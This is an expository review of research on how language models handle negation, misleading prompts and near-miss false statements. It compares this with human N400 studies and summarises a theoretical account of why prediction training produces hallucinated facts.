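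BERT memorized the sentences it had seen but did poorly on unseen ones. In their results table, Kassner and Schütze report an accuracy of about 0.2 on the unseen sentences, but in the appendix they describe it as leveling off at around 0.5. Half of the adjectives are correct in any given gap, so guessing among them would score 0.5. A model that ignored "not" completely would score close to zero, because every word it had memorized after "x is" is wrong after "x is not". An accuracy of 0.2 would therefore suggest that the affirmative sentences misled BERT, as expected from the argument from resemblance. An accuracy of 0.5 would suggest only that BERT had learned nothing useful about the unseen sentences.

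In the last step, the researchers trained the same model on labeled examples for 20 epochs to classify sentences as true or false. It then classified 100% of the unseen sentences correctly.

This result shows that the network could represent what "not" does to "x is good", so the architecture was not the obstacle, at least for a task this simple. Oddly, the paper's conclusion still calls for architectural innovations to deal with facts and logic. The experiment points more toward the training objective as the cause, but it does not isolate the objective's effect. The labels also gave BERT examples of false sentences, which the text never contained, and choosing between "true" and "false" is easier than filling a gap.

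A follow-up showed that BERT can partly learn how negation works by predicting masked words. *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (Kassner, Krojer and Schütze, 2020) again trained BERT from scratch on artificial facts, this time with 5,000 subjects and 1,000 attributes in pairs of opposites. The rule was that "Jupiter is big" goes with "Jupiter is not small". BERT correctly completed 99.98% of the facts in its training text, but only 20.54% of those it had to infer. It reached 80.53% on a rule of implication, such as that every mammal has hair.

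Kassner and colleagues thought that there were too many pairs of opposite attributes. A rule about mammals is the same for every mammal, but to use the negation rule, BERT had to learn the opposite of each attribute separately. When they cut the number of attributes in steps from 1,000 to 125, precision on the unseen facts rose to 91%. BERT could learn to apply the rule from prediction alone, without any true or false labels, once each pair of opposites came up often enough.

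BERT had learned which word goes with "not" for each pair, but it could not reliably apply the more general rule that a statement and its negation exclude each other. In a further experiment, the researchers added attributes that had no opposites, each linked to its subject at random in either an affirmative or a negated sentence. After training, they inserted "not" into the affirmative sentences and removed it from the negated ones. In 38% of cases, BERT predicted the same attribute both ways, completing both "x is" and "x is not" with "b".

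### Were the tests fair?

Negated prompts have no single right answer, and Ettinger's comparison of "bird" with "tree" only partly solves this problem. Training a model to predict text does little to make "tree" a likely completion, because people rarely write "A robin is not a tree".

Kassner and Schütze note that the models also had no way to decline to answer. A person might leave "Havana is not the capital of ___" blank, but LAMA takes the most probable word, however low its probability. Probabilities generally fell when they added "not", but discarding every answer below some threshold did not work, because correct and incorrect answers had probabilities in the same range. BERT-large gave "Cuba" about the same probability in the false sentence as in the true one.

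A reviewer of the paper wondered whether any two similar prompts would have high rank correlations. To check, Kassner and Schütze took prompts that BERT-large had answered correctly, such as one about Einstein's birthplace, and paired each with a prompt of the same form but a different answer, such as one about Newton's birthplace. These pairs had significantly lower correlations than prompts paired with their negations, except for dates of birth and a small group of Wikidata facts. Changing the name therefore usually altered the predictions more than adding "not" did.

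That answers the reviewer's question, but the measure has another weakness. Adding "not" to a prompt about Einstein's birthplace makes one answer false and leaves thousands of other places possible. A model that handled the negation perfectly might move one word far down the list and leave the rest in the same order, so the correlation would stay close to 100. The overlap in top answers is better evidence, and so are single cases like Havana.

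The two papers also differed in their results on more natural sentences. Ettinger found that BERT did well on the more natural negated sentences. Kassner and Schütze looked for the same effect in their SQuAD prompts, which are closer to ordinary language than the templates, and found no reliable preference for true answers. Their 305 prompts cover a much wider range than Ettinger's eight natural contexts, but they have no fixed pairs of endings to compare.

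### Supplying the context

Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) raised a more basic objection in *Context Matters*, arguing that "Birds cannot fly" is sometimes an appropriate thing to say. Someone looking at an ostrich might mean that these birds cannot fly, and the sentence could also appear in a multiple-choice exam, a story or a sarcastic reply. People who read it in isolation assume a context something like a biology lesson and call it false, but a model has no basis for that assumption. On this view, the early tests showed that models cannot guess the intended context, and gave little evidence about whether they understand "not".

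Their own test therefore includes the context. A typical item reads "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to ___". Any answer except "draw" is fine. To make the wrong answer more likely, they first gave each model the sentence "Jessica is a printer and she likes to ___" and used one of its predictions as the disliked activity. They compared these items with affirmative ones, in which Jessica tries to draw as often as possible, so repeating the word makes sense.

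The best model wrongly repeated the activity in about 8% of the negated items, compared with about 52% of the affirmative ones. It was a version of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 Facebook model with the same basic design and objective as BERT but much more training text. Gubelmann and Handschuh had trained it further on more than 300,000 Wikipedia sentences that contained both a negation and a word such as "but" or "rather". These sentences were an unusually helpful selection, but they had no true-or-false labels, so the model was still learning from text. Most of the models without the extra training, including both sizes of BERT, also repeated the activity less often after a negation.

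Gubelmann and Handschuh checked whether the best model was merely avoiding any verb that had followed "doesn't like to". When the second sentence was about a different person, Cleopatra, the RoBERTa models repeated the verb about 86% of the time, so they were evidently tracking who disliked what. Misleading sentences about other people's hobbies hardly affected the best model, whose error rate stayed below about 12%, but an irrelevant remark about the weather raised it to 30%. They concluded that it seemed justified to say this model understands negation.

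Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, repeated part of the experiment and found that this conclusion was too generous. The affirmative and negated items were not minimal pairs, because they also differed in the main verb ("tries to" against "doesn't like to") and often in words such as "however", "so" and "really", which are strong hints in themselves. With "really does like to" in the second sentence, BERT-large repeated the forbidden verb 96.3% of the time. The affirmative items were also a problem. If a model does not repeat a verb even when it would be natural to do so, then not repeating it after "doesn't like to" is no evidence of understanding.

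Kletz and colleagues built a stricter test from pairs of sentences such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___". For each model, they kept only the verbs that the model repeated as its top answer. They then negated one of the two sentences and counted how often the model stopped repeating the verb. As controls, they negated both sentences, which makes "smoke" a natural answer again, or added "very" instead of "not".

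| Change | Good result | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" in the first sentence | High | 1.2% | 16.5% | 66.9% | 82.8% |
| "Not" in the second sentence | High | 3.6% | 44.7% | 27.7% | 64.7% |
| "Not" in both sentences | Low | 1.5% | 9.7% | 12.1% | 43.5% |
| "Very" in the second sentence | Low | 25.5% | 42.9% | 23.3% | 26.0% |

BERT-base reacted far more to "very" than to "not". BERT-large's 44.7% for "not" was only slightly higher than its 42.9% for "very" in the same position. RoBERTa-base reacted strongly to a negation in the first sentence, but the effect mostly disappeared when the second sentence repeated the person's name instead of using a pronoun. Only RoBERTa-large showed roughly the right pattern throughout, but in 17% to 35% of the cases where a single "not" ruled out a verb, it still gave that verb as its top answer.

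RoBERTa-large and BERT-large are about the same size, and both learned by filling in hidden words. The gap between their results is evidence that this kind of training can teach a model something about "not", and it suggests that the amount of text and the details of training matter considerably. It does not show that RoBERTa-large would have passed the earlier tests with facts. Those tests negate facts the model has already learned, such as the link between Havana and Cuba. Kletz and colleagues note that this stored knowledge may outweigh the negation, even in a model that can process it. The tests with hobbies avoid this problem because the model has no comparable stored fact about Jessica.

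The hobby tests included a milder form of this competition, since Gubelmann and Handschuh varied how highly each model ranked the activity beforehand. Both models failed most often when the disliked activity had ranked first for that person. The version of BERT-large with extra training wrongly repeated the activity in almost 40% of those cases, but in only about 2% when it had ranked 50th. For the best RoBERTa model, the rate fell from almost 14% to less than 3%. Some of that fall would occur in affirmative sentences too, because a model rarely repeats a word it ranks low. The words that "not" made wrong in Ettinger's simple sentences had a similar advantage, since both BERT models always ranked them in the top five when "not" was absent.

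## What does ordinary text teach a model about "not"?

Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT handled "not" badly partly because people write far fewer negated sentences than affirmative ones. If so, the failures come from the training text as well as the training objective.

In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) measured how common negation is in English by running a negation detector on several large collections of text and counting the sentences that contained at least one negation.

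| Text | Sentences with a negation |
|---|---|
| Written conversations | 29.92% |
| Movie reviews | 28.97% |
| Books | 28.45% |
| Spoken conversations | 27.43% |
| Book reviews | 22.64% |
| Wikipedia | 8.69% |

The overall share in these counts is about 25%, so negation is not rare. It is less common in Wikipedia, though, and BERT learned from Wikipedia and books. Facts about capitals and birthplaces are also likely to appear in an encyclopedia, so most of the text that teaches a model these facts probably contains few negations. The counts don't measure how often people negate any particular fact, but that must be much rarer than negation overall.

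Many negations also make little difference to the rest of the text. Hossain and colleagues studied test questions that ask whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man with no shirt on is performing with a baton" implies that a man is doing things with a baton, whether or not he is wearing a shirt. They checked 100 sentence pairs with negations from each of three test collections and found that between 48% and 76% of the negations could be ignored without changing the correct answer. Test questions are not ordinary text, but ordinary text probably also contains many negations that hardly affect the words that follow.

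### A weak signal

An invented calculation shows how little a model might lose by ignoring "not". Suppose that one token in 1,000 depends on an earlier negation, and that ignoring the negation costs the model 2 nats on that token. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural.) This is a large error, like giving the right token a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.37. But the average loss rises by only

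0.001 × 2 = 0.002 nats per token

For a model with an average loss of 2 nats per token, that is an increase of 0.1%.

The figure of one token in 1,000 is a guess, but the counts make it plausible. If sentences average 20 words and a quarter of them contain a negation, a negation appears about once every 80 words. At that rate, one token in 1,000 would mean that about one negation in twelve matters for predicting a single later token.

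Early in training, learning grammar and common phrases can reduce a model's loss by much more than 0.002. But in a trillion tokens of text, a billion would depend on a negation, and each of them would push the model slightly toward using it. With enough text and a large enough network, training on prediction alone could therefore remove the error. Consistent with this, RoBERTa-large, which was trained on much more text than BERT-large, did better in the tests with hobbies.

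The calculation assumes that the model learns a general way of using "not" that helps with all of these tokens. Learning negated facts one at a time would bring far smaller gains. For instance, the error after "Birds cannot" in the earlier example would be negligible when averaged over a whole corpus.

### Denying what someone might have believed

Even a model that perfectly predicted the word after "not" would often predict the word that the affirmative sentence suggests, because people rarely deny things that nobody would think. The psychologist Peter Wason argued in the 1960s that people normally use negation to reject something that could plausibly have been true, which he called plausible denial. "A whale is not a fish" is worth saying because whales look like fish. In one of his experiments, people were quicker to complete a sentence such as "Circle number 7 is not red" when all the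 other circles were red.

Gubelmann and Handschuh similarly suggest that people may have more occasions to say that birds cannot fly than that birds cannot breastfeed, although only the second statement is true of birds in general. They cite the linguist Laurence Horn's book *A Natural History of Negation* on the role of context.

In *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, Aithal and Tan (2021) studied reviews of restaurants, hotels, films, products and scientific papers. In the negative reviews, a negation came directly before a positive word more often than before a negative one. The ratio was about 20 to 1 in reviews of scientific papers, with phrases such as "not clear" and "not convincing". Restaurant reviewers often wrote "not" before words such as "good", "great" and "fresh", because people expect food to be good and complain by saying that it wasn't.

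A model that still gives "good" a high probability after "The food was not" is therefore predicting accurately. The negation may be more useful for predicting what comes later. Aithal and Tan trained a classifier that judged 88.6% of sentences with negations in negative reviews to be negative, compared with 44.7% in positive reviews. After "The food was not good", a model can give further complaints a higher probability. It could learn this from text even if adding "not" to a cloze prompt barely changes its predictions, because a cloze prompt tests only the word in the gap.

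Plausible denial could help explain why models produce sentences like "A robin is not a bird" or "Havana is not the capital of Cuba", even though hardly anyone would have a reason to write them. A model might learn a rough version of the pattern, in which "not" comes before whatever word first comes to mind. That version would produce the true sentence "A whale is not a fish", but also the false one about robins.

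In the first version of their paper, Kassner and Schütze report that BERT-large predicted "Plato" after "Platonism is named after" with a log probability of −1.5, or about 0.22 if the logarithm is natural. After "Platonism is not named after", the log probability rose to −0.24, or about 0.79. As with "fly" after "Birds cannot", borrowing from the affirmative sentence alone can't explain the rise. A possible explanation is that people usually write "not named after" when the obvious answer is wrong, as in "German chocolate cake is not named after Germany" (it is named after Samuel German). A model that had learned this pattern would give the obvious name a high probability after "not", even when that name is right.

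BERT-large did better on other negated prompts. It correctly completed "Lexus is owned by" with "Toyota", but its top three answers after "Lexus is not owned by" were Ferrari, Fiat and BMW. After "The capital of X is not", its top answers included "listed", "known" and "mentioned". Kassner and Schütze consider these appropriate, because people write such sentences more often than "The capital of X is not Paris".

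In the most famous example, "Birds cannot fly", it is harder to tell how much of the probability BERT gave to "fly" was an error. We would have to count the words that follow "Birds cannot" in BERT's training text, and Kassner and Schütze don't report such a count.

### Sentences about different people

Singh, Goel and colleagues, in *Probing Negation in Language Models*, propose another way that text could obscure the meaning of "not". "The boy was born in America" and "The boy was not born in America" can both be true if they are about different boys. A model trained on the two sentences in separate documents has evidence that "America" is a good completion with or without "not". A person who heard from one speaker that a box was big, and from another that a box was not big, would assume there were two boxes, but the model may have no way to tell that the sentences are about different things.

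"Einstein", on the other hand, nearly always means the physicist, so a sentence about Einstein and its negation should have different completions. The same is true when the context has already identified the person, as in "The boy was born in America. The boy was not born in ___". It is also true of some sentences whose subject could be any of many things. Every diesel car runs on diesel, so "The diesel car does not consume ___" should never end in "diesel".

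Singh and colleagues illustrate the idea with invented probabilities. Suppose that a sentence about what "the boy" likes to eat could refer to either of two boys. A model that can't tell which boy the writer meant has to average over both:

P(word, given the text) = Σ P(word, given the text and the boy) × P(boy, given the text)

where the sum runs over the two boys. The table applies this to three foods.

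| Who "the boy" is | "The boy likes to eat" | "The boy does not like to eat" |
|---|---|---|
| First boy | **meat 0.5**, vegetables 0.3, fruit 0.2 | **fruit 0.6**, meat 0.3, vegetables 0.1 |
| Second boy | **fruit 0.6**, vegetables 0.2, meat 0.2 | **vegetables 0.5**, meat 0.3, fruit 0.2 |
| First boy with probability 0.9 | **meat 0.47**, vegetables 0.29, fruit 0.24 | **fruit 0.56**, meat 0.30, vegetables 0.14 |
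| Either boy with probability 0.5 | **fruit 0.40**, meat 0.35, vegetables 0.25 | **fruit 0.40**, vegetables 0.30, meat 0.30 |

For each boy separately, adding "not" changes the top answer. When both boys are equally likely, "fruit" is the top answer to both sentences, with the same probability, and a model that predicts this is correct. Singh and colleagues, whose probes found that models register "not", suggest that such cases act as noise in training. A model may then fail to learn when "not" should change its answer, and so give the same answer about Einstein with or without it.

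This is still a hypothesis. Singh and colleagues tested only factual statements, because they had no data that separated clear references from unclear ones, and they did not test whether models track the ambiguity. The hobby tests fit the idea, since RoBERTa-large did fairly well when the text made clear who disliked what. But those tests also involved no competing stored facts, which could explain the good results equally well.

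Ordinary text probably makes "not" harder to learn, but Kassner and Schütze's artificial corpus is evidence that the way people write doesn't fully explain the difficulty. Negations were common in that corpus, and each made-up name always had the same properties, yet BERT still did poorly on the sentences it had not seen.

### How people's brains respond

People show similar failures, at least in the first half second after reading a word. Electrodes on the scalp can record the N400, a negative change in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. It is larger when the word fits poorly with what came before, as "socks" does in "He spread the warm bread with socks".

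Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, showed people simple sentences in parts, such as "A sparrow / is not / a vehicle", and asked them whether each sentence was true. In affirmative sentences, the voltage was more negative after false endings than after true ones, between about 250 and 450 milliseconds after the last word appeared. In negated sentences, it was more negative after the true endings. "Vehicle" therefore produced a more negative voltage than "bird" after both "A sparrow is" and "A sparrow is not".

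Fischler and colleagues concluded that the response reflected a mismatch between "sparrow" and "vehicle", not the falsehood of the whole sentence. They supported a theory in which a reader first considers "A sparrow is a vehicle" and only then applies the negation. Earlier reaction-time experiments had also supported this theory. People usually take longer to recognize a false affirmative sentence than a true one, but the reverse is true for negated sentences.

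Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, suspected that the strange sentences were to blame. They wrote 320 sets of four sentences, with a true and a false sentence in both affirmative and negated form. Thirty students rated the sentences from 1 to 5 for truth and for naturalness. They then kept the 120 sets whose true negated sentences were rated most natural and the 120 whose true negated sentences were rated least natural. The first group included the statement that scuba diving isn't very dangerous with proper equipment, and the second included the statement that bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous. The true negated sentences averaged 3.90 for naturalness in the first group and 1.93 in the second, although people rated both groups as clearly true.

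Another 28 students read the sentences one word at a time while electrodes recorded their responses. They did not have to judge whether the sentences were true. The analysis covered 24 of the students, because the recordings from the other four had too much interference.

In the natural sentences, false words produced a larger N400 than true words, and adding "not" did not detectably change this effect. The readers' brains had evidently processed the negation by then. In the unnatural sentences, false words produced a larger N400 only in the affirmative versions, while true and false words produced similar responses in the negated ones. Nieuwland and Kuperberg propose that after "Bulletproof vests aren't very", readers expect a word that makes the sentence both true and worth saying, such as "comfortable" or "cheap". "Dangerous" makes it true but too obvious to mention.

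Even the unnatural sentences did not reproduce the reversal that Fischler and colleagues found. Nieuwland and Kuperberg suggest this is because "robin" and "bird" are more strongly associated than "bulletproof vests" and "safe", but the experiments also differed in their tasks and in how quickly the words appeared. They do not rule out that people sometimes process negation in two stages.

Later evidence is mixed. *Informative Use of Negation*, a study in which people guessed the meanings of made-up words, found that "not" did not affect the N400 even when the negation was useful. Time also seems to matter. In *Event-related potential correlates of negation in a sentence-picture verification paradigm* (2008), people read a sentence and then saw a picture. When the picture appeared after a short delay, the N400 depended on whether the sentence had mentioned the pictured object. Negation affected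 the N400 only when the delay was 1.5 seconds.

Context can also make the final judgment easier. Souza Filho and Hafri (2025), in *Pragmatics mitigates the cost of negation*, had 75 people judge comments on a robot that was learning to identify shapes. When the robot had made a mistake that a negated comment could correct, people judged true and false negated comments about equally fast. When there was no mistake to correct, they judged the true ones more slowly than the false ones. They were right more than 75% of the time in every condition.

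BERT's predictions resemble these responses only in part. BERT also favored "bird" after "A robin is not a" and did better on the natural negated sentences, which Ettinger had taken from Nieuwland and Kuperberg. But on the unnatural ones, it always gave the false word a higher probability than the true one, whereas the N400 did not clearly differ between the two. Even where the results are similar, they don't show that brains and models process negation in the same way.

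The N400 is an early response, and people can still work out the answer before they speak or press a button. But a language model's probabilities directly determine which word it writes. The brain studies therefore make BERT's errors less surprising as first reactions, but they don't show that people would give the same answers.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* cites both N400 studies as evidence that people first call up the original meaning and then use it to decide what to exclude. Fischler and colleagues' results fit that account, but Nieuwland and Kuperberg argued against it. In the paper's own tests, the more confident the models were in an answer, the more often they repeated it after "not". By contrast, a person who is sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easy to name a city that isn't.

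## Which other false statements gain from resembling true ones?

Adding "not" is one of many small changes that can make a true sentence false. Others include swapping two nouns, replacing a word with its opposite and getting a date slightly wrong. If models give statements high probability because they resemble common text, some of the false statements produced by these other changes should also get high probability.

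### Misleading words in the prompt

Kassner and Schütze also tested whether one extra word could lead BERT-large to a false answer. They put a wrong answer and a question mark in front of prompts that the model had completed correctly, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". They called the added words misprimes, after priming experiments in psychology, in which one word affects how people respond to the next. In this example, the probability of "talk" rose from about 0.06 to 0.82, and that of "fly" fell from about 0.61 to 0.08.

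They built four versions, which they illustrated with the prompt "Munich is located in ___":

- **Version A** adds a random word, such as "Dinosaurs?"
- **Version B** adds the correct answer to another question of the same kind, such as "Somalia?"
- **Version C** adds a wrong answer that BERT-large had already ranked highly, such as "Prussia?"
- **Version D** adds the same word as version C, followed by 20 short neutral sentences such as "Good to know."

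The table shows the percentage of correct answers that became wrong.

| Source of the facts | Prompts | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places of birth | 386 | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| Wikidata (largest group) | 7,034 | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| ConceptNet | 146 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 70.6 |
| SQuAD | 51 | 33.3 | not tested | 68.6 | 60.8 |

Tempting wrong answers placed before a prompt lowered BERT's accuracy more than random words did, even when 20 sentences separated them from the prompt. Kassner and Schütze suggest that BERT mainly matches the prompt against similar sentences in its training text and against recent words. BERT did resist some of the wrong answers. For example, it still completed "Quran is a ___ text" with "religious" when the prompt followed "Secular?".

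"Talk? Birds can talk" is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems, because writers often repeat words, which makes a recent word a sensible guess for the next one, and because the text reads naturally as a question and its answer. A more convincing example is "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of ___", which BERT completed with "Antioch" instead of "Jerusalem". But here too, the words around the false completion raise its probability, whereas "Birds cannot fly" is supposed to get its high probability from a true sentence in the training text.

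### Swapped roles

Swapping two nouns in a sentence changes who did what but keeps the same words. Ettinger tested BERT on 44 pairs of such sentences from an experiment with people. "Served" is a natural ending for "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ___" but odd for "The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had ___".

Both BERT models ranked "served" first in both sentences, but its probability was lower in the odd one, by 0.6 in BERT-large and 0.37 in BERT-base. Over the whole set, BERT-large gave the ending a higher probability in the right sentence 86.4% of the time, and BERT-base did so 75% of the time. The differences were often tiny, exceeding 0.01 in only 43.2% of cases for BERT-large and 31.8% for BERT-base. By comparison, people chose the ending about 23 percentage points more often in the right sentence.

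These scores can't be compared directly with BERT's 0% on sentences like "A robin is not a ___", because the two tests measure different things. The role test compares the probability of one word in two sentences, while the negation test compares the probabilities of two words in the same sentence. If negation were scored the way roles are, Kassner and Schütze's prompt about relativity would count as a success, because "not" made "Einstein" less likely, but "Birds cannot ___" would still count as a failure. The role results show that BERT uses word order, but they don't show how much worse it handles "not" than roles.

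### Opposites

Opposites occur in similar contexts, so a false sentence like "Ice is hot" might gain probability from "Ice is cold". In *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused*, Hénot-Mortier (2024) tested four models, including GPT-2 and BERT, on a related question about negated opposites, using 107 pairs. People tend to take "He is not tall" to mean that he is fairly short, but are less likely to take "He is not short" to mean that he is tall. "He is not tall. She too is short." should therefore sound more natural than "He is not short. She too is tall."

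Three of the four models gave the more natural pair a higher probability overall. In GPT-2, however, most of the difference came from the first adjective, before the inference could matter. Words like "tall" are generally more common than their opposites, and GPT-2 tended to give more common words a higher probability.

Hénot-Mortier also plotted the models' internal states for each adjective with and without "not". The plain adjectives formed one cluster and the negated ones another, whereas "not tall" should have been close to "short" if the models treated "not" as reversing the meaning. This is only weak evidence that the models don't represent the reversal, because a two-dimensional plot shows only the largest differences between states, and the presence of "not" may be one of them. Similarly, a simple similarity score failed to separate antonyms that Diera and Scherp's probe could identify.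 None of Hénot-Mortier's sentences was true or false in itself, so the study doesn't show whether "Ice is hot" gains probability from resembling "Ice is cold".

### Definitions that almost fit

*Do Language Models Know What Words Mean?*, a Brown University study by Wang, compared negation with another kind of false statement that resembles a true one. Wang asked four models whether definitions fitted 713 adjective-noun phrases, such as "bad debt". Some definitions were correct and some had "not" added. In the third condition, Wang kept the correct definition but replaced the phrase with its nearest neighbor in meaning, chosen from 167,292 candidates using BERT's internal states.

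Wang counted a definition as accepted if words such as "true" and "yes" had a higher total probability than words such as "false" and "no". The table shows the percentage of definitions that each model accepted, calculated from the accuracy figures. An ideal model would score 100, 0 and 0.

| Model | Correct definition | With "not" added | With a neighboring phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10.2 | 2.4 | 7.5 |
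| Falcon-RW-1B | 64.2 | 46.3 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 91.6 | 55.0 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.2 | 30.6 | 52.2 |

GPT-2 rejected 92.5% of the neighboring phrases, which were close in meaning but wrong, but only because it rejected almost everything. Comparing acceptance rates within each model accounts for such overall tendencies. In all four models, adding "not" lowered acceptance more (by 8 to 37 percentage points) than switching to a neighboring phrase did (by 3 to 13).

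When Wang added two labeled examples to the prompt, Llama 3 improved, accepting 68.9% of the correct definitions, 24.0% of the negated ones and 38.6% of those with a neighboring phrase. GPT-2 and Gemma began to accept nearly everything. Wang suggests that they copied the last label in the prompt, but that label was "False", so copying it would have made them reject nearly everything.

Some of the near misses may also have been partly correct. If the nearest neighbor of "bad debt" were "bad loan", the same definition would fit both fairly well. Wang doesn't report checking for this.

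Ettinger found better results on near misses when the prompt contained more information. In one of 34 short passages, a man can't get the red color off his face after a woman kisses him, and he asks her to stop wearing "that ___". In 79.4% of the passages, BERT-large gave the expected word (here "lipstick") a higher probability than both a related word ("mascara") and a less related one ("bracelet").

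### Impossible and merely unlikely events

The strongest evidence beyond negation comes from Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*. They tested dozens of base models on sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ___". A doctor, patient or guest could discover a cure, although a guest would be surprising. Medication and stamps can't, but "medication" belongs to the same topic as "cure" and "disease".

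The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. Each comparison covers 154 pairs of English sentences.

| Possible ending | Against an unrelated impossible ending ("stamp") | Against a related impossible ending ("medication") |
|---|---|---|
| Typical and related ("doctor") | 100% | 98.1% |
| Unusual but related ("patient") | 97.4% | 79.4% |
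| Unusual and unrelated ("guest") | 79.4% | 31.0% |

The model did very well when the possible ending was also the more related one. When the impossible ending was more related, the model gave the impossible sentence a higher probability more than two-thirds of the time. Every other model also scored below chance on that comparison, from 17% to 43%. On a similar set of 57 Mandarin pairs, scores ranged from 22% to 50%.

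Larger models did no better. Michaelov and colleagues tested the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points during training. Scores on the other comparisons generally rose with training, but scores on "guest" against "medication" never rose meaningfully above chance. If anything, the larger models got worse with more training. This differs from the other errors of generalization discussed earlier, which larger models should make less often. But the largest model in the study had only 14 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for today's leading models.

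Word frequency also mattered, as models did better when the possible word was common and worse when the impossible word was common. Relatedness still had an effect after Michaelov and colleagues controlled for word frequency. They tested only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does something that only a living being can do. Some sentences of this kind could be read figuratively, but people in the original experiment had rated them much less plausible than the possible ones.

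A harder problem is that people would rarely write either sentence, so nobody knows how often "guest" or "medication" would follow this context in an enormous corpus. Without those frequencies, we can't say how far the models are from a perfect predictor. The results do show that a base model's probabilities are a poor guide to what is possible when the impossible word fits the topic better.

### Facts that follow no rule

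Unlike the examples so far, some false statements that resemble true ones can't be ruled out with ordinary knowledge. Kassner and Schütze give the example of "Newton was born in 1641" and "Newton was born in 1642". Nothing about Newton's name or work indicates which year is right, so a model has to have seen the date.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that prediction leads to false statements about such facts even if the training text contains no errors. Their result is therefore separate from the problem of models repeating common misconceptions. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The proof turns the model into a classifier that judges whether a text is valid:

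1. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each set.
2. Make a test in which half of the examples come from the same source as the training text, and are therefore valid, and half are errors picked at random from E. The valid half can include facts that the model has never seen.
3. Let the model "accept" a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, and "reject" it otherwise.
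4. Compare the classifier's mistakes with the errors that the model makes when it generates text.

The result is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a text the model generates is false. The misclassification rate is the share of test examples that the classifier gets wrong. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and the share of the source text those texts make up.

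The proof is short. Twice the misclassification rate equals the share of source text that the model rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the share of errors accepted is at most their total probability. By the definition of δ, the share of source text rejected is at most the model's total probability for all rejected texts, plus δ. Some rejected texts are errors, and the rest are valid texts with a probability of at most 1/|E| each, so the valid ones add at most |V|/|E|. The probabilities of the accepted and rejected errors sum to the error rate, so twice the misclassification rate is at most the error rate plus |V|/|E| plus δ, which rearranges to the bound.

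Suppose that someone's birthday is missing from the training text. Ignoring leap years, there is one true statement of the date and 364 false ones. A model with no information can do no better on average than to give each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all the dates. It is right about the errors and wrong about the true date, for a misclassification rate of 1/2. Because it accepts nothing, δ is zero, and

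error rate ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 0.997

The actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 0.997.

The model could avoid the error by writing "I don't know", but the training objective may penalize this. If writers always give a date in this context, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates has a loss of log 365, or about 5.9. A model that gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly over the dates has a loss of about 10.5. More generally, Kalai and colleagues show that if δ is not zero, the model could reduce its loss by scaling the probabilities of the accepted texts up or down, so training by prediction tends to make δ small.

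Real training text contains some birthdays many times, some once and others never. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many are missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of examples whose fact appears exactly once approximates the probability that the next example will contain a new fact. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts some terms from this bound, so with δ = 0 the guaranteed error rate is about 19% for a billion training examples and only about 8% for a million.

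Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a similar bound for a simpler case, without prompts or the option of saying "I don't know". *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that simulations by Miao and Kearns support the predicted link between new facts in the training text and false statements. However, *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of Kalai and Vempala's bound guarantees nothing once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of statements the corpus leaves out.

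A model might still accept false statements even after seeing every fact. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that if true statements are scattered at random among a huge number of plausible ones, a model with limited memory will tend to accept many false ones as well.

These results don't mean that assistants have to make up birthdays. The bound applies to models whose δ is small, and post-training can increase δ. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

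### Why the bound does not cover negation

The birthday bound is high because no rule connects a person to a date. Negation follows a rule, so a model that has learned that birds can fly, and what "cannot" does, has the information to reject "Birds cannot fly". Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones, such as the results of arithmetic, and see no statistical reason for a model to get the systematic ones wrong. Negating a known fact is systematic in the same way. BERT learned to apply the rule in Kassner and Schütze's artificial corpus once it had labeled examples.

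The ratio of right to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, also makes the bound useless here. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and one right one, but "Birds cannot ___" has far more right answers than wrong ones, since birds can't drive, vote or do most other things. |V|/|E| is then much larger than 1, and the bound falls below zero. Even in a choice between one true and one false statement, |V|/|E| is 1, which is enough to cancel the misclassification term at its largest.

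Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions with exactly one right answer. With two choices, a model's error rate must be at least the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same type could achieve. Their example is an old kind of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It gives the same answer after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". The first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind", so if both sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time.

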